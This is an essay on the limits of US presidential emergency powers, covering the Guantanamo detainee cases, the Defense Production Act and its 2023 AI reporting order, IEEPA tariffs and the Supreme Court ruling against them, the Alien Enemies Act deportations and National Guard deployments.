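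The government never gave Hamdi that hearing. It sent him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004, after he agreed to give up his US citizenship. The Pentagon set up military panels within days of the ruling for the foreigners it held at the naval base in Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. Detainees had no lawyers at these hearings and could not see classified evidence. The panels cleared 38 of 558 men.

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, faced trial before a military commission that President George W. Bush had created by order. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court held that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions and the military justice code Congress had enacted. The reasoning was close to that of the steel case because Congress had already set rules and the president had departed from them. Several justices noted that Bush could ask Congress for the authority he wanted.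 He asked, and within four months Congress passed the Military Commissions Act, which authorized commissions and barred foreign detainees from challenging their imprisonment through habeas corpus.

Bush and Congress were now acting together, which is when Jackson had ranked presidential power highest, but they still lost in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The Court ruled 5 to 4 that Guantanamo detainees have a constitutional right to habeas corpus and struck down the part of the act that took it away. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born Bosnian citizen, finally got a hearing, and that November a judge found the evidence against him insufficient and ordered his release. Congress did not try again to deny detainees access to the courts. It later barred the government from spending money to bring them to the United States, which blocked Obama's plan to close the prison.

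| Detainee | Seized | Supreme Court ruling | Freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaser Hamdi | Late 2001 | June 2004 | October 2004 |
| Salim Hamdan | November 2001 | June 2006 | January 2009, after a short sentence |
| Lakhdar Boumediene | October 2001 | June 2008 | May 2009 |

Boumediene spent more than seven years in custody. Hamdan had already served his sentence when an appeals court threw out his conviction in 2012 because the offense had not been a war crime when he committed it.

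Imprisonment is an obvious injury, and judges have ruled on its legality for centuries. They could also order a hearing, or even a release, without stopping a war. A person who objects to the war itself has none of these advantages in court. Even in detention cases, the executive could avoid some rulings. It held Jose Padilla, an American citizen arrested in Chicago, in military custody for more than three years, then moved him to the civilian courts while the Supreme Court was deciding whether to hear his case.

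### When Congress said stop

Congress has had the most success limiting military action by cutting off funds. In June 1973 it attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override him. But the fiscal year was about to end and he needed money to keep agencies open, so he accepted a compromise that cut off funds for combat anywhere in Indochina after August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

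In 1993, after 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, President Clinton promised to withdraw most American forces by March 31, 1994. Congress then barred spending on military operations in Somalia after that date unless it approved more. The law made it harder for Clinton to change his mind, but it did not force a withdrawal he opposed.

Unless Congress can attach limits on military action to a spending bill that the president needs, it has to override his veto to impose them. In early 2019 both chambers passed a joint resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war against the Houthis in Yemen, by 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. Trump vetoed it. In January 2020 he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed in Baghdad, partly on the authority of the 2002 law against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Congress passed a resolution against further hostilities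 with Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House, and he vetoed it too. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to override the first veto and 49 to 44 to override the second, each time 13 votes short of the required two-thirds.

In both veto messages, Trump denied that the United States was engaged in the hostilities Congress wanted to end. The Office of Legal Counsel had written in 2018 that Congress accepted or ratified presidents' use of the military, but within two years majorities of both chambers had voted twice to end hostilities they had not authorized.

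## The Defense Production Act, 1950 to 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so a president who wants to keep using it needs majorities in both chambers, whereas he can continue a national emergency with only 34 senators, enough to sustain his veto of a resolution ending it. Congress passed the act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Three of its seven original titles survive, and none of them requires a declared emergency. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other orders, Title III lets him finance production, and Title VII lets him demand information and bring competing firms together.

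### Rated orders

Section 101 lets the president make a company accept a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and perform it before its other work. Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, testified in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025) that the power also covers contracts between two private firms, such as a weapons maker and its subcontractor, but not employment contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without causing real hardship.

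An order gets priority only if it carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is certified for national defense use. Of the two ratings, DX comes before DO, and both come before ordinary commercial orders. GE Aerospace's notice *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012) gives suppliers 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), a firm must normally accept, and it cannot charge the government more for the priority. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms or wants something it does not supply.

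Suppose a factory makes 50 valves a day and has promised a paper mill 1,000 of them in 20 working days. On the first morning, a shipyard sends a DO-rated order for 600 valves, due on the same date. The factory cannot use the mill's order as a reason to refuse. It spends the first 12 days on the shipyard's valves and the remaining 8 making 400 for the mill, which gets its other 600 up to 12 working days late. If a missile program then sends a DX-rated order for 200 valves with the same deadline, the mill gets only 200 on time.

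The mill may lose a good deal of money, but it cannot recover the loss from the factory, because section 707 protects a firm from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act. The act also gives the mill no compensation from the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs the system, if the shipyard left out the certification statement, the order was not rated, and a factory that put it first has no defense under section 707.

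During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines and said the military's demands on its suppliers had caused the delays. A jury awarded Eastern millions of dollars, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 1976, partly because it thought section 707 of the Act could also cover informal government requests for priority.

A firm that willfully disobeys a rated order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, so the prison term and the government's power to seek a court order matter more. Most rated orders are routine. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or roughly 350,000 a year.

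### Federal money for private industry

Title III authorizes financial support for production. Sections 301 and 302 cover loan guarantees and loans. Section 303 lets the president buy goods, promise to buy them later, subsidize production and install equipment in private factories.

Before using section 303, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without his help, and that the help he proposes is the most cost-effective and practical way to get it. He must also notify the congressional committees that oversee the act. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress.

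The president can waive these conditions during any national emergency, or if he decides that a shortage would severely impair the country's defense. At least one national emergency has been in force every day since November 1979, so on a literal reading the waiver has been available ever since. President Biden used the waiver in 2023, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

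That leaves money as the main limit on Title III. Congress put about $952 million into the act's fund in the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the next six. Congress separately provided $10 billion in 2021 for pandemic supplies under any part of the act. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

The government has also begun to buy shares. In July 2025 MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, which does not explicitly authorize such investments.

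### Surveys, subpoenas and agreements between competitors

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if he thinks he needs it to administer or enforce the act. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey industries for weaknesses in military supply. In November 2026 Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. Newsroom America files the announcement under the act. A firm that refuses to answer faces the same maximum fine of $10,000, and the government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

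Competitors who meet to divide up work or share production plans risk breaking antitrust law. Under Section 708, the president can approve a "voluntary agreement" among them, which gives them a defense if someone later sues over what they did under it. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work.

Trump invoked section 708 for munitions in June 2026, as the war with Iran drained American stockpiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The statute uses the same wording, and "may" makes the test easy to pass. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial policy chief, had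 been working on an agreement since about the previous September. He wanted companies to work together on shortages that none could fix alone. This is a sensible use of the law, and close to what Congress had in mind in 1950.

### From the Korean War to infant formula

The original act gave the president much more control over the economy than today's does. Title II let him requisition property through the process that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome for the steel mills. Three other titles let him set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress let these four titles lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009.

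The remaining powers apply to many more situations than they did in 1950. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, attributes most of this growth to a broader definition of "national defense". The original definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". Congress declared energy a strategic and critical material in 1980, and the current definition includes energy production. Congress added preparation for natural disasters in 1994, the protection and repair of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009.

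Each addition had a reasonable purpose. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, mostly to house people and restore electricity. In April 2020 the health department used Title I to order 30,000 ventilators for COVID-19 patients from General Motors under a $489.4 million contract. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so the order probably did more to secure parts than to change the company's plans. Two years later, during a shortage of infant formula, Biden used Title I to give manufacturers priority over other buyers of ingredients.

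Using the Act for clean energy was more contentious. In June 2022 Biden determined that solar panel parts, heat pumps and several other products were essential to national defense, which made their producers eligible for Title III money. Some members of Congress objected that this was climate policy. Defenders could answer that the Act's definition of national defense already mentioned energy, and that the military depends on the same electrical grid as everyone else. Both points are fair, but they would justify funding coal equally well.

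The Trump administration has since made that case. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Republicans put $1 billion for the act into their 2025 budget law without instructions on how to spend it, because budget rules discouraged them from adding any. The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. In October 2026 it announced up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials had opposed. Republicans in competitive House races stood beside cabinet secretaries at both October announcements.

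On October 22, twelve days before the midterm elections, Trump determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense. He said in a memo that the country could not supply enough in time because of limited financing, slow permits and supply chain problems (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The sharp rise in fuel prices since the start of the Iran war was a real problem, but the United States was already the world's largest producer of crude oil, at about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. If its oil industry qualifies for help, almost any major industry probably would too. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames presidents of both parties for turning the act into a general tool for subsidizing the industries they favor.

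### The AI reporting order

Biden was the first president to use the act on AI developers. His executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on section 705 to make companies report three kinds of information to the Commerce Department:

- their plans to train very large models, and how they would protect the training from theft or sabotage
- who held the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how the company secured them
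- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous

The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Probably no general-purpose model released by October 2023 had passed the 10^26 threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

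Companies began reporting in early 2024. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, which would have made it hard to compare results across companies. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. The order could not ensure this, because a company could report alarming results and still release its model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

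Republican lawmakers and business groups objected that Congress wrote the act to help the government obtain supplies, and that Biden was using it to regulate an industry from which he was ordering nothing. Some critics also disliked the threshold, because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

Commerce had surveyed whole industries under section 705 for decades without buying anything from them, which weakens the first objection. Asking what the country's AI companies can build, and whether a foreign government could steal it, fits that practice well. Requiring regular reports on the safety of commercial chatbots fits less well, because section 705 covers only information that serves the act. No court ruled on the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

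Section 705 still had the same wording, so he and any later president could issue a similar order without asking Congress. The act came up again in 2026, in threats against the AI developer Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Does the expiry date limit the president?

Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950. It used to extend the act for several years at a time, but recent extensions have been much shorter.

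| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defense authorization law of August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law of November 12, 2025, after a lapse of six weeks | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization law of December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law of September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The September 2026 stopgap therefore extended the act, but only for ten weeks. The extension is a single sentence in the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026), between provisions on a food aid program and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. These votes are very weak evidence of what members think of the Defense Production Act, because members were voting on whether to keep the government open.

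During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. But existing rated contracts kept their priority, and the law firm Haynes Boone thought that agencies could arguably place new rated orders under those contracts. Section 707's protection from lawsuits and section 708 on voluntary agreements have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

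The armed forces can also rely on other laws. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for military goods, and it does not expire with the Defense Production Act. It is one of the statutes Truman could have used against the steel companies. President George H. W. Bush used it and similar laws in January 1991, because the Defense Production Act had lapsed the previous October and the Gulf War was about to begin. Congress renewed the Defense Production Act that August and made the renewal retroactive.

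So a short lapse does little harm to a president, and Congress has not used one to punish anybody. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown and ended with it. The expiry date has still mattered, because Congress can end powers by not renewing them, which leaves the president no bill to veto. Wage controls, price controls and requisition ended this way in 1953, while the powers based on Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, which had no end date, lasted until 1978.

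A refusal would affect everything at once. Members who dislike coal subsidies would have to let submarine contracts lose their priority too, or attach conditions to the renewal and risk a veto. On December 3, 2026, the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, through March 31. If Congress extends the act to the same date, the Democratic majorities that take office in January will decide whether to renew it, and on what terms.

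### The reform bill

The House Committee on Financial Services approved the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) by 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| When the president can use rated orders | Whenever he thinks national defense requires it | Only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency |
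| Who makes the section 303 determination | The president | A member of an interagency committee |
| Large section 303 projects | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless the president waives it | Written notice to Congress above $100 million, with no waiver |
| Buying shares in a company | Not mentioned | The government's stake must stay below 15%, and the company must be unable to raise the money privately on reasonable terms |
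| Maximum fine for withholding information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The new condition on rated orders is weaker than it looks, because the president could meet it by declaring a national emergency. It would also add a step to ordinary military purchasing, which uses hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year in peacetime. Moving the section 303 determination to another official would change little if the president can fire that official.

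The rules on money are better. Congress would give up its right to approve large projects but would receive notice of them, which the president could not waive. That notice would be more useful than the approval requirement, which presidents have been waiving anyway. The bill would also bar aid to any company in which the president, the vice president, a member of the interagency committee or one of their close relatives holds 20% or more of any class of shares. It would limit each subsidy to a year, with extensions of up to 180 days if the president explains to Congress why the market still needs it.

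The bill would also expand the act's definition of national defense again, to include public health emergencies, and raise the amount the fund can carry over from one year to the next from $750 million to $2 billion. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider how AI and several other fields affect national defense. The longer extension would help companies plan, but Congress would not have its best opportunity to bargain over these powers again until 2031.

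## Emergency declarations since January 2025: tariffs, deportations and troops

President Trump declared three national emergencies on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, over the Mexican border, energy supplies and drug cartels. By the end of his first 100 days he had declared eight. President Biden declared two in his first 100 days, and President Obama declared none in the first 100 days of either term, according to Truthout's *Trump Has Issued 8 National Emergencies Since Reentering the White House*. Three of Trump's other five concerned drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and the remaining two concerned the International Criminal Court and the trade deficit. In July he declared one over Brazil, which was prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally. In January 2026 he declared one to protect Venezuela's oil revenue from creditors and another over Cuba.

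That makes at least eleven, but published counts differ. A New York Times analysis, relayed in beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, found ten in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump utilizes national emergency declarations to deploy agenda* found at least 12 in the first seven months. The three drug orders are hard to count because they formally extended the border emergency to new countries, so they could be treated as three emergencies or as none. On any count, the pace is high compared with earlier terms. From 1981 until January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to the same Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared 13 in his entire first term.

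Many of the new declarations rest on IEEPA, which presidents have long used routinely. Diamond's count excludes IEEPA orders, so it better reflects domestic use. Diamond found that Trump issued roughly as many other emergency orders in one year as any president since 2000 had issued in four or eight. The count includes every other order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", a crude filter that also misses the deportations and troop deployments described below.

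Federal agencies have cited the energy emergency, for example, to keep coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews. Over the same period, the administration cited national security to try to stop offshore wind construction, and five courts blocked it. If the administration believed the country was short of electricity, it would presumably want the wind farms built. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

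### Two emergencies and a tariff on everyone

Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done before. He relied on the drug emergency to put a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, which he doubled to 20% a month later. In April 2025 he declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. China's rate under that order began at 34%. Within about a week he raised it to 84% and, a day later, to 125%, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145%.

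Congress could have ended either emergency by joint resolution. On April 2, 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. On April 30, a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49 to 49 tie. That October, the Senate passed three resolutions in three days, against the tariffs on Brazil (52 to 48), the tariffs on Canada (50 to 46) and the worldwide tariffs (51 to 47).

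The House did not vote on any of these resolutions that year. A committee has 15 calendar days to report such a resolution, so in March 2025 the Republican majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions on the drug tariffs. It later suspended the deadline for resolutions on the trade-deficit emergency too. The suspensions lasted until February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension, 217 to 214. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. No resolution had reached Trump when the Supreme Court ruled nine days later.

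### "Regulate" and "importation"

Several small businesses and 12 states had sued. The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to set tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended entirely on IEEPA. The statute lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, two words that stand 16 words apart. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, six justices held that those words do not include the power to tax. (The company in the case's name had sued in the wrong court, and the justices ordered its suit dismissed. The ruling against the tariffs came in a companion case.)

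Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the six, began from the rule that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Many federal laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one that also lets them tax it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading, but nobody thinks it can tax trades. IEEPA lets the president regulate "exportation" as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

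Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, noted that IEEPA's key sentence has nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction to which they apply, such as "transfer" and "importation". Of the 99 resulting combinations, a power to tax imports would be the only one that raises revenue. She also pointed to the laws in which Congress does let presidents set tariffs. Each has a cap, a time limit or a required investigation, and a president who could use IEEPA instead would never need to use those laws.

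In a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine. He wrote that so large a power needed clear authorization from Congress, and that the stakes were far greater than in earlier cases. The government itself had pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes are exempt from the doctrine, as the Court had in the student debt case. He also refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the president no power to impose them in peacetime.

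Kagan thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost under the ordinary rules of interpretation. Gorsuch replied that she was using the doctrine without admitting it, and Kagan answered that she had not adopted it. Three justices reject the doctrine's demand for special clarity, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. In later cases, a challenger who needs the doctrine to defeat a president's foreign policy measure can therefore count on at most three votes.

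### The case for the president

Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, makes a serious case that IEEPA authorizes tariffs. Dictionaries define "regulate" as to control or adjust by rule, and a tariff controls imports. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports, and in 1975 a specialized appeals court upheld it under the same wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress copied that wording into IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh argued that Congress would hardly have reused language that had just justified a tariff if it had wanted to exclude tariffs. Congress's researchers had concluded in 2024 that a president probably could use IEEPA to impose them.

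Roberts answered that one lower court's ruling does not settle what a word means. That court had also stressed the limits of Nixon's tariff, which lasted less than five months and stayed within rates Congress had authorized. Trump relied on the same wording to claim tariff power without those limits.

Kavanaugh also found it odd that IEEPA would let a president block every product from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. The majority replied that taxing imports is a different kind of power from blocking them, not a lesser form of it. One practical reason to accept this is that a tariff raises money for the government, so a president has less reason to use it sparingly than an embargo, which raises none and quickly angers importers and their customers.

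The two sides also disagreed about how Congress could check the president. Roberts wrote that only a veto-proof majority could restrain a president who held this power. Kavanaugh called that wrong, because Congress can refuse to fund the tariffs' collection or hold up the president's nominees. Congress does have those tools, but neither chamber used them to stop the tariffs in the year they lasted. For most of that year, the House also suspended the count of calendar days that would have forced a vote on ending the emergencies behind the tariffs.

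### Replacement tariffs

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling "might not substantially constrain" presidents, because other laws could support most of the same tariffs. On the day of the decision, Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs and imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The emergency declarations stayed in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a March 2026 renewal for one of them, a 1995 declaration over Iran. Trump had used that declaration for another tariff order two weeks before the ruling.

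The other tariff laws have conditions that Trump's reading of IEEPA did not.

| Law | Highest rate | Time limit | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, as Trump read it | None | None | An emergency declaration |
| Section 122 | 15% | 150 days, unless Congress extends it | A large and serious balance-of-payments deficit |
| Section 301 | None | Four years, renewable if an industry that benefits asks | An investigation by the US trade representative |
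| Section 232 | None | None | A Commerce Department finding of a threat to national security |

On May 7 a divided Court of International Trade, the federal court for customs disputes, held the section 122 tariff unlawful too. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* explains that the majority distinguished the trade deficit from the "balance-of-payments deficits" Congress had in mind in 1974, when the phrase had a narrower meaning. An appeals court suspended the ruling, saying it "may be incorrect". The tariff expired in July, when its 150 days ran out. The administration replaced it with section 301 tariffs on 60 economies, which it said had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Importers have challenged those tariffs as well.

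Kavanaugh was largely right that tariffs would continue, but the president lost the ability to set any rate overnight. The worldwide rate under section 122 stayed at 10%, and the section 301 tariffs required an investigation that began in March and took about four months. That process would not allow a repeat of the week in which China's rate nearly quadrupled. Still, the finding that 60 economies all have the same fault suggests that an investigation can be a fairly weak constraint when the investigator works for the president.

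### Refunds, and who has to sue

The government owed importers roughly $166 billion in tariff refunds, according to CBS News' *Businesses starting to receive their IEEPA tariff refunds* (2026). The Supreme Court had not said how to repay it, or whether one court could order repayment to everyone (Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About…Managing The Aftermath*). On March 4 the trade court ordered refunds for all importers, whether or not they had sued (Barnes & Thornburg's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026)). The first money arrived on May 12. By early August the customs agency had paid $100 billion, about 60% of what it had collected, according to a BBC report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration just handed out $100,000,000,000 in 'Liberation Day' tariff refunds*. Only importers get refunds, so shoppers who paid higher prices depend on them to pass the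 money on.

The remaining dispute concerns older shipments. Customs calculates the final duty on a shipment some months after it arrives, and the importer then usually has 180 days to protest before the bill becomes final. The government says it will reopen final bills for importers who filed their own suits. In July a judge ordered it to do so in about 3,700 cases, and payments under that order began in October. The government has appealed the relief for everyone else, arguing that the court had no power to grant it to companies that never sued. National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* reports that on October 8 the judge certified a class action for importers with final bills, which may avoid that objection.

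The government's argument follows *Trump v. CASA*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Trump had ordered agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States to parents without permanent status, and three federal judges had blocked the order nationwide. The Court held, 6 to 3, that federal judges probably cannot issue such "universal" injunctions, but it did not decide whether the order was legal. The majority reasoned that Congress gave federal courts the kinds of remedies that English courts of equity used in 1789, and that those courts gave relief to the parties before them. Under the ruling, a judge may protect people outside the case only when that is necessary to give a plaintiff complete relief.

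Administrations of both parties had complained about universal injunctions, and with some reason. Opponents of a policy could sue in several places and needed only one sympathetic judge to stop it everywhere. But the new rule also means that a president can lose in court and go on applying the same policy to people who have not sued. *CASA* left three ways to get broader protection:

- A class action covers everyone in the class, if a judge agrees that their claims are similar enough.
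- A state may need a broad order to get complete relief for itself.
- The Court expressly left open whether judges may set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act.

A tariff case is about as favorable to challengers as a case can be, because the government has a record of who paid what. Even so, eight months after the ruling, some importers still did not know whether they needed to hire a lawyer to get their money back.

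### The Alien Enemies Act

Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act on March 14, 2025. Without a declared war, a president can use the act to detain and deport a country's citizens only if its government carries out or threatens an invasion or "predatory incursion". Presidents had used it only three times before, all in declared wars. The proclamation said that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that Trump tied to Venezuela's government, was carrying out both an invasion and an incursion. US intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for this, according to Vladeck, in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?*

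The White House published the proclamation the next day, a Saturday, when officials were already moving detainees to planes. Judge James Boasberg in Washington issued two orders that day to stop deportations under it, the first for the people who had sued and the second for everyone the proclamation covered. The government did not turn back the planes in the air. It delivered more than a hundred men under the act to a high-security prison in El Salvador, and later argued that the written order did not cover people who had already left US territory. Vladeck, a law professor, calls this defiance and criticizes three appeals judges for not doing so. He seems right, given the ordinary meaning of an order to stop a deportation. Many of the men stayed in the prison until a prisoner exchange with Venezuela in July.

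On April 7, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to cancel Boasberg's orders. The majority held that detainees must file habeas corpus petitions in the district where the government is holding them, which meant Texas. According to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*, the Court did not rule on what the act means. All nine justices agreed that detainees could go to court, and the majority required the government to give them enough notice to do so.

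Less than two weeks later, the government appeared ready to deport a group held in northern Texas with about 24 hours' notice. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, the Court barred the removals. This time its order covered a whole proposed class of detainees, and the government obeyed. In May the Court held that the notice had been too short.

In September a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled 2 to 1 against Trump on the main question. The majority largely did not question the president's account of events and asked whether those events met the conditions of the Alien Enemies Act. It concluded that encouraging illegal migration is not the same as sending "an armed, organized force" (CBS News, *Appeals court blocks Trump from deporting Venezuelan migrants under Alien Enemies Act*). Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, objecting that his colleagues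 were making the president prove his case "as if he were some run-of-the-mill plaintiff" (The New York Sun, *Trump’s Surprising Deportation Defeat at Conservative Appeals Court*).

The full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and in August 2026 dismissed it without answering the question. By then the government had deported all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, so a ruling could no longer help them. The government had avoided a ruling on Jose Padilla's military detention in much the same way twenty years earlier. The Supreme Court's order protecting detainees in northern Texas still stands, according to a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quoted in El Diario NY's *¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros* (2026), and the ACLU has other suits pending.

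As far as is publicly known, the government has deported nobody under the Alien Enemies Act since the flights of March 15, 2025. Vladeck regards that as a defeat for the administration, and in practice it is one. But no appellate ruling now in force holds that the proclamation was unlawful, so a later president could try the same thing and would again have a few hours to act before a court intervened.

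### The National Guard

State governors normally command the National Guard. A 1903 law, now section 12406 of title 10, lets the president take control of it during an invasion, during a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". In June 2025, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections, Trump used this law to send 4,000 California Guard members to Los Angeles, where people were protesting immigration raids. He did not declare a national emergency or invoke the Insurrection Act.

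A district judge ruled for California within days. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended that ruling and said courts owed the president a "great level of deference". That deference made the law easy to use. When Trump moved to deploy troops in Portland, Oregon, that autumn, Judge Karin Immergut barred him from using Oregon's Guard. The administration sent troops from California's Guard instead, and the next day she issued a second order covering every state's Guard. Another appeals panel then lifted her first order, relying partly on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

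In Chicago, the government lost even under the deferential standard. On October 4, Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and troops from Texas followed. A district judge blocked the deployment, and an appeals court agreed that there was too little evidence to justify it.

The Supreme Court ruled on different grounds in *Trump v. Illinois*, an interim order of December 23, 2025. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the army and the other regular armed services, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard under this clause only if the regular military is unable to execute the laws, and the majority reasoned that this condition applies only where the military may lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids the military to do so unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows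 it. Trump had named no such statute, so he could not use the clause. The majority did not have to decide whether Chicago was dangerous, or whether courts may review a president's findings on such questions.

Three justices dissented. Justice Alito complained that Illinois had won on an argument it had given up. The Court had revived that argument by asking for new briefs. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the army too far away to help, and thought the majority's reading would stop the president from calling up the Guard. He also warned that the ruling might lead presidents to send regular troops instead, since it did not address the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with the army. This worry is realistic, since Trump had sent about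 700 Marines to Los Angeles alongside the Guard.

The government obeyed, and on December 31 it dropped its effort to keep control of California's Guard. Trump announced the same day that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026) quotes him as saying the troops might return "in a much different and stronger form".

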